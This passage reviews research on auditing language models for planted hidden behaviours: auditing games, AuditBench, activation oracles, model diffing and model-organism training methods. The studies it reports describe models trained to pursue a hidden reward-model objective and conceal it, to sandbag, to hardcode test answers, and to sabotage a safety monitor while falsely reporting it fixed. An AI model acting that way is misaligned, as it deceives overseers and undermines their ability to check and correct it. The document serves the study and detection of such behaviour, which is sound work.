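GRASP removes a direction from training updates without requiring anyone to interpret it. The researchers first fine-tune the model in the ordinary way and examine how its weights changed. They assume that the unwanted trait pushes the weights the same way in every example, while a varied task pushes them in many different ways, so the largest single component of the change should belong to the trait. They then discard the fine-tuned model and start again, removing that component from every update. If the assumption is wrong, GRASP may remove part of the task instead. Knowing what the direction means could help someone notice this.

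Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also used real posts from finance forums on Reddit. They fine-tuned a small model to give financial advice, using 3,407 posts, 70% of which were right-leaning. The model's chance of giving a right-leaning answer on subjects such as immigration rose from 34% to 47%. It rose to only 40% with GRASP, and to 46% with a variant of CAFT that used GRASP's directions.

Although the text was natural, the researchers had created the imbalance themselves. The training also made the model's financial advice worse. On a scale from 0 to 5, the content of the advice scored 1.69 before fine-tuning, 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.99 with GRASP.

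### Cheap rivals again

Stopping training earlier may prevent emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, and it appeared late in training, after the models had nearly finished learning the task. In a second set of experiments, with medical data, stopping early avoided a related spread of untruthful answers in 67% of cases. Like deleting gendered words, early stopping needs no extra data and no knowledge of the model's internals, so a fair evaluation of CAFT should include it as a baseline.

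Better data also remain hard to outperform. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared five defences, though not CAFT. One, drawn from interpretability, added a steering vector for "evil" during training, so that fitting the data required less change to the weights in that direction. This prevented broad misalignment after ordinary fine-tuning, but it could stop a model from learning its task in reinforcement learning, where training rewards good outputs instead of supplying them.

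The best defence overall was to mix in harmless examples from a general dataset. Kaczér and colleagues chose examples that a normal model predicted much better than deliberately misaligned models did. Randomly chosen examples worked less well and made the model's answers less coherent. Knowing something about the fault therefore helped, but the researchers learned this from the models' outputs and used it to choose data.

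The training data of Tülu 3, an open language model, contained a cue that nobody had planted. Answers to some two-part maths questions included the phrase "I hope it is correct", and the model learned to add it when answering such questions. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained on the same data without the phrase never used it. Once somebody had noticed the problem, deleting the phrase from the data was enough to fix it.

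## Finding behaviours planted in language models

The researchers who tested SHIFT knew that their classifier relied on gender, because they had arranged the data that way. In an auditing game, by contrast, one group of researchers trains a language model to have an unwanted behaviour, and a second group, the auditors, has to work out what is wrong with the model without being told which fault to look for. The first group knows the ground truth, so it can check the auditors' answer.

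### A model with a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and a different group of colleagues ran the best-known game of this kind in 2025. Their model organism was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective of getting high scores from its reward model. Companies train chatbots partly on human ratings, but people can't rate every answer, so a second network, the reward model, learns to predict the ratings and scores the answers instead. A chatbot can learn to exploit the errors in the reward model's predictions.

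Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* how the researchers planted the objective. They first trained the model on invented documents about a University of Oxford study that had supposedly found 52 biases shared by all reward models. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

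To win, the auditors had to find the objective that explained the model's behaviour, not just notice an example of it, such as chocolate in an omelette. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the objective.

SAEs played a part in this, and Google DeepMind lists extracting a hidden goal as one of their proven uses. But the team notes that a small fraction of the documents in the auditors' dataset were the ones used to plant the objective, and that these were obviously suspicious. Some solutions therefore amounted to a "fancy semantic search", which matches text by meaning instead of exact words. Google DeepMind doubts that this would work on a real hidden goal, but still thinks the game taught researchers something about how to find one.

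Later experiments support this reservation. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic researchers had AI agents (language models that can use tools and carry out many steps by themselves) play the same game. Unlike people, agents can play repeatedly without remembering the answer. A single agent won only 13% of the time, and agents tended to fixate on an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data were both key to winning.

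However, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, these agents won with an SAE trained on data that included the invented documents but failed with one trained on other text. The agents may therefore have been using the SAE as another way to search the documents.

In their own version of the game, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents did better when they could search only the data from the first stage of training than when they could search all of it. Agents with access to all the data assumed that the fault came from the later stages and looked there, while those limited to the first stage often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once.

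### Winning without the documents

Auditors of a real model can't count on finding documents that describe its hidden goal, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether agents could win without access to the training data. They used a new tool called a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Like an SAE, it converts activations into a readable form and then approximately reconstructs them, but it uses ordinary sentences instead of a list of features. One language model writes a description *z* of the activations *a*, and another turns *z* back into activations *â*. Training reduces the error ‖*a* − *â*‖², so the description has to contain information about *a*.

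With the NLA, agents could find the hidden objective without the training data. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions of the model's activations, and found the habit described as a known bias of reward models. An SAE trained on the same general text didn't help. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of reward-model bias.

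The agents still had some help that a real auditor would lack. Earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias just before the middle of the network, so the researchers trained the NLA on that layer. When NLAs were trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through, their descriptions included individual biases but not reward models. The descriptions can also contain false details, such as the name of a historical source that isn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust broad themes more, especially when the same claim appears at several neighbouring tokens.

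### The logit lens and activation oracles

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare many tools on many models, because one game with one model can't show which tools work in general.

The logit lens uses a step that every language model already performs. At the last layer, the model multiplies its activations by a matrix *U* to get a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the activations *a* of an earlier layer:

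scores = *Ua*

The highest-scoring tokens in the logit lens at a given layer give a rough idea of what the model would output if it stopped at that layer. Suppose a model plays a guessing game in which it may give hints about the word "moon" but never say it. If "moon" scores highly halfway through the network but no longer does by the end, the logit lens has revealed the secret word. But it only shows single tokens, so it is less suited to a secret that takes a sentence to explain.

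An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give the oracle a prompt with placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "Is this statement true?" After the oracle's second layer, they add the activations *v* from the other model to the oracle's own activations *h* at each placeholder:

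*h′* = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖

The formula rescales *v* to the length of *h* so that activations from different sources have a similar influence. The researchers trained the oracles on about a million examples. In each one, the oracle had to answer a question about instructions the other model had received, answer a yes-or-no question about a text, or predict the words just before or after the activations it was given.

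Karvonen and colleagues then tested an oracle on 20 models, each fine-tuned to keep a word secret. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method, based on the logit lens. The oracle's training had included no activations from such models, so it had learned something more general than its training tasks. On two of the three kinds of secret tested, it matched or beat the best black-box method, which was to make the model continue a sentence such as "The secret is".

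It can be hard to tell how an oracle arrived at its answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer from that text alone, as anyone reading it could. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that the answers come with no indication of confidence, and cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

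### How AuditBench works

Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in certain circumstances. For example, one model favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally.

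They planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents reporting that PRISM-4 behaves this way.

Many of the resulting models admitted the behaviour when asked. An earlier announcement of *AuditBench* gives confession rates of about 9% for models trained on transcripts and 51% for models trained on documents. To make the models less likely to confess, the researchers extracted confessions with an automated process and had another language model rewrite them so that they no longer revealed the behaviour. They then trained the models in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used only the rewritten answers as examples to imitate. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also used the original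 confessions as examples to avoid, and it made the models harder to expose.

The test used 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of training against confession. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and write its system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. In 12 of the 13 configurations, it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent had to submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if another language model judged any of them to be right. The agent investigated each model 16 times in each configuration, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations.

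The white-box tools were SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering vector. One kind pushed the model towards honesty, and the other pushed it towards the state it is in when it is made to begin an answer with a confession.

Three of the black-box tools changed how the agent could prompt the model. Prefilling forces the model to begin its answer with chosen words. User sampling makes it write the user's next message instead of its own. Text completion removes the chat format and has the model continue raw text. The researchers also made a "scaffolded" version of each, in which a second language model writes 20 or 100 different inputs and the agent receives all the results. The last black-box tool gave the agent summaries of test conversations by Petri, an auditing agent from Anthropic that tries many scenarios on a model.

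### Which tools helped

| What the agent had besides plain chat | Success across all 56 models (%) |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0 |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6 |
| Nothing | 35.5 |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Petri summaries | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

Activation oracles and steering towards confession were the best white-box tools, but neither came close to the scaffolded black-box ones. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model. The average effect of the five white-box tools, compared with plain chat, depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

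| How the behaviour was planted | Change with SFT against confession (points) | Change with KTO against confession (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| Transcripts | less than 1 | −3.8 |

White-box tools therefore helped only on the models that were easiest to audit. Steering towards honesty lowers these averages and probably accounts for much of the loss on the KTO models. Even so, on the hardest models, those with transcripts and KTO, no tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 did worse.

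The best black-box result also depends heavily on the type of model. Scaffolded text completion succeeded 87% of the time on document-trained models with SFT and 83% on those with KTO. For the overall figure to be 58%, it must have averaged only about 31% on models trained on transcripts. A tool that makes a model continue raw text has an obvious advantage when the secret came from raw text. (The way researchers plant a behaviour can make it easier to read from activations, too.)

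One commenter on the announcement called the results a meaningful setback for using this kind of interpretability in auditing. The researchers had trained the models to resist questioning, a black-box method, but had done nothing to hide the behaviours from white-box tools. That should have given the white-box tools an advantage, and it did not. Another commenter agreed about present tools but thought the results were much weaker evidence against future white-box methods. The second view seems fairer, particularly because the results also depend on how well a fairly small language model used the tools it was given.

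### When the evidence isn't enough

Some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They could detect it because they had also tested the tools without an agent. In those tests, they showed the tools' output to a language model that knew the right answer and asked it whether the output would lead an auditor to that answer.

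Evidence from the tools did help the agent find a planted opposition to AI regulation. The model had been trained to express scepticism whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation on AI. On the document-trained model with SFT, the agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs with plain chat and eight with SAEs. The SAE produced features about AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias showed. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and text completion. This model was one of 12 that the researchers had used while tuning their tools, so the tools may do less well on an unfamiliar one.

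The SAE evidence was just as relevant for a model that cheats on programming problems. When this model can't solve a problem, it writes code that hardcodes the answers the tests expect and presents it as a complete solution. The evidence included a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. But the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code in response, and never checked for hardcoded test answers.

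Sheshadri and colleagues offer three explanations for the gap. The simplest is that agents don't use their tools enough. Agents given ordinary text completion didn't use it at all in two-thirds of runs. These agents succeeded only about 15% of the time on the document-trained models whose behaviours the scaffolded version reliably exposed. Scaffolding mostly helped by doing work that the agents could have done themselves.

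A noisy tool can also distract an agent from what it would otherwise have done well. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agents followed these false leads. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with plain chat. They were better at spotting a model's tendency to agree with users' mistakes, which they identified in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for plain chat. But they found a model's strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for plain chat.

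Finally, it is easier to recognise evidence for a known answer than to think of the answer. Someone who knows that a model cheats on tests will see why a feature for programming formats matters, but an agent that doesn't know has to choose among many possible explanations. Agents had the same difficulty with black-box evidence. One model became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the agents mistook this for flattery even though Petri's summaries described it directly. Casper had argued that finding the right hypothesis is also the hard part of reverse-engineering small networks. People had similar trouble with saliency maps when nobody had told them which cue to suspect.

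The gap may therefore narrow as agents improve, as Sheshadri and colleagues suggest. For now, researchers will tend to overrate a tool if they judge it by whether its output looks informative to someone who already knows the answer.

### Training a model to describe itself

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, try to avoid this problem by having the model state the hypothesis itself. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, giving each a known behaviour, such as always choosing the cheapest home or making spelling corrections that introduce new errors. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, that made each copy describe its behaviour when asked. To audit a new model derived from Llama, they add the adapter and ask the model to describe its behaviour.

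On AuditBench, agents with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. These figures come from the benchmark's first version. Sheshadri and colleagues later retrained the KTO models and repeated their experiments, so the 59% can't be compared directly with the 58% for scaffolded text completion.

The adapter also partly worked on a copy of the hidden-objective model that other researchers had rebuilt on Llama. Across 100 questions, the model's answers revealed 16 of the 52 biases with the adapter, compared with two without it. None of the answers stated that the model was trying to score highly with a reward model. The SAE in the NLA study also revealed separate habits but not their cause.

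A harder test came from a UK AI Security Institute game in which auditors had to find models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of ability. The auditors lost, and none of ten detection methods was reliable. With the adapter, the two sandbagging models described some form of sandbagging in 33% of answers, but models from AuditBench, which don't sandbag, did so in 16%. An auditor could treat such a difference as a reason to look more closely, but one such answer would be weak evidence of sandbagging.

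### What stays artificial

In AuditBench, every model has a hidden behaviour, and the agent knows there is one to find. The agent can also make ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones. Real auditors don't know whether there is anything to find, and a false accusation could delay the release of a harmless model.

For the game in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two harmless models without this training. When engineers asked one saboteur to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, it deleted the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that the problem was fixed. Petri generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who didn't know which models were saboteurs had two hours to judge the results.

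The researcher classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. Petri's overall reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. Petri almost always flagged sabotage by the other two in its notes on individual conversations, but this evidence got lost among thousands of conversations in which even the harmless models sometimes behaved erratically. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations. This resembles the tool-to-agent gap, except that here a person closed it. The game was easier in one respect, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage.

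Planted behaviours are also artificial in that researchers add them in a short, separate round of training at the end. To test how much this matters for their adapter, Shenoy and colleagues compared adding two AuditBench behaviours after they had trained the adapter with having them in the model from the start. The model described the behaviours in 22% and 26% of answers when they were added later, but in only 8% and 10% when they were there from the start. An adapter that learns to report what has changed will be less help with a fault that was there all along. The behaviours present from the start were also planted, so the test can't show how the adapter would do with a fault that had developed by itself.

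AuditBench contained a fault that nobody had planted. Sheshadri and colleagues found it without looking at any activations, by having a language model read the transcripts of their investigations for unexpected behaviour. Some models continued past the end of their answer and wrote the user's reply as well. This happened in 20% of the transcripts checked, almost all of them from KTO models. The cause was a mistake in the training data, where about 11% of the pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. After the researchers corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate in the worst one fell from 66% to 0.6% on a set of test prompts.

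## How the way a behaviour is planted changes the result

AuditBench planted the same hidden behaviours in four groups of models, using a different method for each, and white-box tools were much help with only one group. A tool's score on a model organism may therefore depend as much on the training method as on the tool. Real faults don't come from these training methods, so researchers need to know which methods, if any, produce models that resemble those with real faults.

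### Traces in unrelated text

Researchers usually make model organisms by narrow fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on data about a single subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this leaves a trace in the model's activations even when it processes unrelated text. They found the trace by comparing the trained model's internals with those of the original model, a method called model diffing.

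The study covered 33 model organisms with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, such as that cakes should be baked at 450°F. Others gave harmful advice or kept a word secret in a guessing game, and one showed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers.

The researchers ran 10,000 passages of ordinary web text through the original model and the fine-tuned one. For each of the first five tokens, they took the activations *h* at the middle layer, subtracted the original model's from the fine-tuned model's, and averaged over all the passages:

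*δ* = average of (*h*_tuned − *h*_original)

Averaging the differences across passages mostly cancels the changes that depend on the passage and keeps anything that fine-tuning adds to every passage. For example, if three passages gave the differences (2.1, 0.3), (1.9, −0.4) and (2.0, 0.1), the average would be (2, 0), and the 2 would be the trace of fine-tuning.

Minder and colleagues used Patchscope to put *δ* into words. They gave the model a prompt in which each word is followed by a copy of itself, inserted *δ* at the last token of the prompt, and recorded which tokens the model predicted next. At the most informative position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were related to the subject of the fine-tuning. They also used *δ* as a steering vector while the fine-tuned model answered 20 requests unrelated to the fine-tuning. A model trained on risky financial advice answered a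 request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by recommending high-growth stocks.

An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had been trained to do, and another language model graded its answer from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant the agent had found the broad subject, and a grade of 4 or more required details.

| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more (% of organisms) | Grade of 4 or more (%) |
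|---|---|---|
| Traces and five questions | 91 | 30 |
| Traces only | 82 | 24 |
| Fifty questions, no traces | 39 | 1 |

The comparison was fair in that every agent could question both models, and the agents without the traces also saw ordinary answers to the 20 requests. But simple questioning is a fairly weak baseline. The black-box tools that did best on AuditBench used more elaborate prompting, and similar prompting might have narrowed the gap here.

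The trace appears in the models' output probabilities as well as their activations. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next token, and finds that these reveal the subject of the fine-tuning even when the text is unrelated to it.

### Why narrow training leaves a trace

Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its error by representing "cake" all the time, whatever it is reading. To test this, they removed the fine-tuned model's change along the trace and left everything else alone. With *v* as the direction of *δ*, scaled to length 1, the new activations were

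*h*_tuned − ((*h*_tuned − *h*_original)·*v*)*v*.

This made all three models worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two of them also became better at predicting ordinary web text, as one would expect if the trace was learned from the documents and hurt prediction on other text. The third became slightly worse on web text, but by about as much as when the researchers did the same with unrelated directions.

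Ordinary training doesn't seem to have this effect. When the researchers applied their method to the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot, they found little or no trace. They also compared some organisms with the raw model from before chat training, so the difference included both the chat training and the planted false facts. The agent did about as well as before, because the short round of narrow training at the end had left a stronger trace than the much broader training before it.

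There are other reasons to be careful with narrow fine-tuning. The training error depends only on the narrow task, so the rest of the model's behaviour can drift in ways that broader training would correct. What a model learns this way may also disappear when the context changes. So even findings that don't rely on the model's activations could be wrong about ordinary models.

Narrow fine-tuning is still a reasonable model in some cases. Companies let customers fine-tune models on narrow data, so results about narrow training apply directly to the resulting models. Results can also generalise when researchers understand a phenomenon well enough to say when it should occur. A future model that schemes against its developers might also think about its scheme even in unrelated conversations, in which case a model organism with an overly prominent secret would resemble it.

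### The Model Organism Lottery

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted the same behaviours in several ways and tested how easily the same tools could find them. The behaviours were three harmless quirks: treating eight false claims about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in any discussion of military matters. They made 61 models from OLMo 2 1B, whose training data are public, and Gemma 3 1B.

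Six of the seven training methods add the quirk to a finished model. They use example conversations, invented documents or direct preference optimisation (DPO), each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. In DPO, a model sees pairs of answers and learns to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

The seventh method, integrated DPO, repeats a stage of OLMo's original training with the quirk worked into less than 2.5% of about 378,000 preference pairs. Of the seven, it most closely resembles how a quirk might arise by accident, for example because the people who rated the answers happened to like Italian food.

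A model that shows its quirk more often may be easier to expose, and AuditBench did not control for this. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. For OLMo, the cake models gave a false fact in 23% to 31% of relevant answers, and the Italian food models showed their preference in 9% to 15%. The submarine models mentioned submarines in 75% to 81%, compared with 21% for OLMo without any special training. The quirks almost never appeared in answers to unrelated questions. The researchers excluded the submarine models trained on documents, because a language model could often guess the quirk just by reading their ordinary answers.

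They tested four tools: activation oracles, steering with the activation difference, the logit lens, and the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for changes in the model's representations between layers. They also tried SAEs on some of the Gemma models but did not include the SAEs in the main results. On unrelated prompts, only one of 12 models had an SAE score above what noise would produce.

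They also made 96 models by distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the answers of a "teacher" that already has the quirk. Each student started from the other base model. The table shows how often an investigator could name the quirk from an activation oracle's descriptions.

| How the model acquired its quirk | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1 |
| Integrated DPO only | 10.8 |
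| Distillation, all trained teachers | 16.3 |
| Teacher trained on conversations | 28.9 |
| Teacher trained on documents | 21.7 |
| Teacher trained by DPO on a finished model | 6.0 |
| Teacher trained by integrated DPO | 4.8 |

Activation oracles did much better on directly trained models than on students, even though the students showed their quirks about as often as their teachers did. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training data have an unnatural style, which the tools detect. A student learns only from its teacher's answers, where the quirk appears in otherwise normal writing.

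Distillation doesn't always hide a quirk, however. The researchers made some teachers by describing the quirk in the prompt, and oracles did well on these teachers' students. But those results are hard to interpret, because some of the students also showed the quirk in unrelated answers.

Integrated DPO gave the lowest or second-lowest scores for oracles and steering in essentially every comparison. The ranking of the other training methods depended on the quirk, the tool and the base model. Among models with the submarine quirk, those trained on entirely synthetic data were harder to interpret than those trained on rewritten examples from existing datasets, although both mentioned submarines about equally often. Shuffling the training data made little difference, so the gaps between methods are unlikely to be due to chance, but the researchers checked this only for the cake quirk, which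 was hard to detect anyway.

These were small models with harmless quirks, and the findings may differ for a large model that conceals something serious. Even so, the results show that a score from a single recipe doesn't measure how well a tool works in general.

### Does diluting the data help?

Minder and colleagues had proposed reducing the traces by mixing unrelated web text into the fine-tuning data. With 40,000 documents about false facts, adding only 4,000 unrelated texts greatly reduced the traces. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. They advised researchers to mix in as much unrelated data as possible while ensuring the model still learns the behaviour.

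Szablewski and colleagues used equal amounts and found no reliable benefit. In eight comparisons with activation oracles on OLMo, mixing clearly lowered the score in two, raised it in two, and made little difference in four. With the logit lens, mixed models tended to be somewhat harder to read, but many scores were too close to noise to compare.

One possible explanation is that Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the behaviour constant. In the earlier experiment, dilution also weakened the false facts, especially in Llama 3.2 1B, whose traces disappeared most quickly. Producing an equally strong quirk from diluted data may take more training. The OLMo cake model trained by DPO saw 2,688 examples without mixing and 13,504 with it. Half of the 13,504 were unrelated to cakes, but the model still saw about two and a half times as many cake examples as it did without mixing. This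 extra training may have restored some of what dilution removed.

This can't be the whole explanation, because in the other two models Minder and colleagues tested, dilution reduced the traces a lot but weakened the false facts only a little. The studies also differed in scale and method. Minder and colleagues diluted only document training, with tens of thousands of documents, while the OLMo models trained on documents in the later study saw fewer than 1,500 examples each. Minder and colleagues had found that using fewer documents weakens the trace, so there may have been less of it for dilution to remove in the later study.

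Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, advise against mixing in chat data without a specific reason. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to have a bias in medical questions, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. Mixing in chat data made the models' written reasoning less like the original model's in all six comparisons. With one dataset, 11.1% of the reasoning came out as bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the original. Their models had almost no readable traces to begin with, so mixing had a drawback and no benefit. It makes sense to measure the traces before deciding whether to mix in chat data.

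### Damaged models

Training can also make an organism worse in ways unrelated to the planted behaviour. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) used two methods to compare an ordinary Gemma model with one trained to assume that the user is a woman. Neither method detected the assumption, but both detected real side effects of the training. The trained model gave shorter, less detailed answers and sometimes repeated itself.

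Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) reports that such damage is common. The group tested publicly released organisms, including some from AuditBench. Most still did well on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, but became worse at following instructions and less consistent in choosing between options. An AuditBench version of Qwen3-14B trained to defer to users produced properly formed reasoning only 56% of the time, compared with 100% for the original.

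Some organisms also repeated their training data without being asked. Of 18,584 texts generated by the Qwen models trained on AuditBench's invented documents, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 (the fictional assistant in those documents) or its fictional maker. When asked what had inspired an author to write a book, one model replied that it was PRISM-4's communication style. In a sample of 300 texts with such mentions, 41% were responses to prompts unrelated to AI or the model itself.

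One of AuditBench's makers replied that they had deliberately trained the Qwen models without reasoning, which probably explains the broken reasoning, and that their main results came from Llama models. Another commenter thought "fried" was too strong a word, because MMLU scores had dropped only slightly and nobody should expect a model trained to be poetic to follow precise instructions as well as before. But this commenter agreed that the planted behaviours were too prominent for a good test of auditing.

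The repeated training data are a serious problem for that purpose. In another comment, a team of independent researchers described a tool that has an organism write many texts and picks out those to which it assigns a much higher probability than a trusted reference model does. These texts often reveal the planted behaviour. The team reported that an auditor with this tool identified the behaviour in 73% of AuditBench cases, more than with any other tool they compared. They pointed out that a future deceptive model would not reveal its hidden behaviour this way, so a tool could score very well on the benchmark and still be useless against such a model.

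### More realistic models can be easier to read

Wang and colleagues propose that a model organism should show the planted behaviour when it is supposed to, keep the original model's abilities, and produce natural reasoning and activations. They measure how natural the reasoning is by asking a language model to tell the organism's solutions to maths problems from the original model's. For activations, they use the method of Minder and colleagues and count how many of the resulting tokens concern the planted behaviour.

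They applied these measures to models from the Lottery study. Two cake models gave false facts equally often, but one chatted normally while the other got stuck repeating itself. Models trained on conversations mixed with chat data lost some chat ability and natural reasoning. Those trained on documents about cakes had readable traces.

With the logit lens, Wang and colleagues found that more realistic organisms were easier to read, whereas the results for integrated DPO suggest the opposite. Across 19 of the Lottery models, those with higher MMLU scores were easier to read (a correlation of 0.76, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking). The correlation was 0.61 for chat ability and 0.58 for natural reasoning. One possible reason is that the logit lens relies on the model's own way of turning activations into words, which may work less well in a damaged model.

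The medical models showed no such general pattern. The Jacobian lens revealed more of the racial bias in organisms with better medical knowledge, but less of the gender bias in organisms with better chat ability. All these results are correlations, so they can't establish that damage causes a tool to fail or succeed. But they do show that researchers can't judge how realistic an organism is by how hard it is to read.

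### Pando and the option of asking the model

Researchers who plant a behaviour also choose what the model will reveal about it when asked. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule that used one to four of ten listed facts. A third of the models learned to explain their real rule, a third learned to give a false explanation that cited irrelevant facts, and the rest learned no explanation.

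An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's decisions in 90 other cases. The table gives the percentage the agent predicted correctly.

| Extra information | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
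| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |

When the model explained itself truthfully, reading the explanation worked best. Otherwise, only the two gradient-based methods helped. These were the plain gradient, which is the oldest kind of saliency map, and relevance patching, a related but more refined method. Zhong and colleagues found that the gradient scores for a fact depended largely on whether the model's rule used it. The scores from the logit lens and SAEs barely depended on this, and the logit lens scores depended mainly on which fact was being scored.

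The advantage of gradients is smaller than it looks. A simple program that was given only the form of the rules and the ten decisions, and took a vote among all the rules consistent with those decisions, scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% without looking inside the model. A real auditor wouldn't know the form of the rule, but the program's scores show that the internal information added little.

The logit lens's poor result in Pando may also be partly due to how the researchers trained the models. Wang and colleagues examined 80 of these models and found that their chat ability was 86% of the original model's and their reasoning scored only 47% for naturalness. Retraining the models by DPO with the same rules repaired much of the damage, and the logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

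### When there is no original to compare with

Model diffing needs a version of the model from before the behaviour appeared, which researchers always have for a model organism. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) introduce a diffing method related to SAEs and report that it reliably found the planted behaviour in ten organisms. It beat other SAE-based methods and matched simpler ones. But these were the kinds of organism that Minder and colleagues had used, including models with false facts and secret words, and each had an exact original for comparison.

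Szablewski and colleagues measured how much it helps to compare a fine-tuned model with a reference model. In one submarine model, they applied the logit lens to the difference between the two models' last-layer activations, and words related to the quirk received 69% of the probability on average. When they applied it to the fine-tuned model alone, those words received about 0.001%. Most cases were less extreme, but the strongest results generally depended on having a reference model. With the logit lens, the choice of reference also mattered a great deal. Results often changed when the reference was a model given the same ordinary preference training without the quirk, rather than the common ancestor of both models.

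A company auditing its own model would have earlier versions, but each would differ from the final model in many ways, most of them intended. If the fault came from the first stage of training, every version might have it. Minder and colleagues could find planted facts by comparing an organism with the raw model, but only because narrow training leaves a strong trace. A fault from broad training would probably be much harder to find.

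Comparing models can still be useful outside these experiments. The two methods that missed the planted assumption about gender found previously undocumented differences between a preview version of Google's Gemini and the stable release.

### Recommendations for future tests

Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on model organisms made in many different ways, and giving little weight to the result from any single model. They also recommend matching how strongly the models show the behaviour, and reporting that strength. The tests should include models made by integrated training where possible, but this requires the model's original training data and repeats a whole stage of training. Distilling from a teacher trained by DPO took much less compute and produced models that were at least as hard to interpret.

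Wang and colleagues also favour DPO, because it preserved more of the original model's abilities than training on example answers. They then repair some of the remaining damage by moving each weight part of the way back to its original value:

new weight = (1 − *q*) × original weight + *q* × fine-tuned weight

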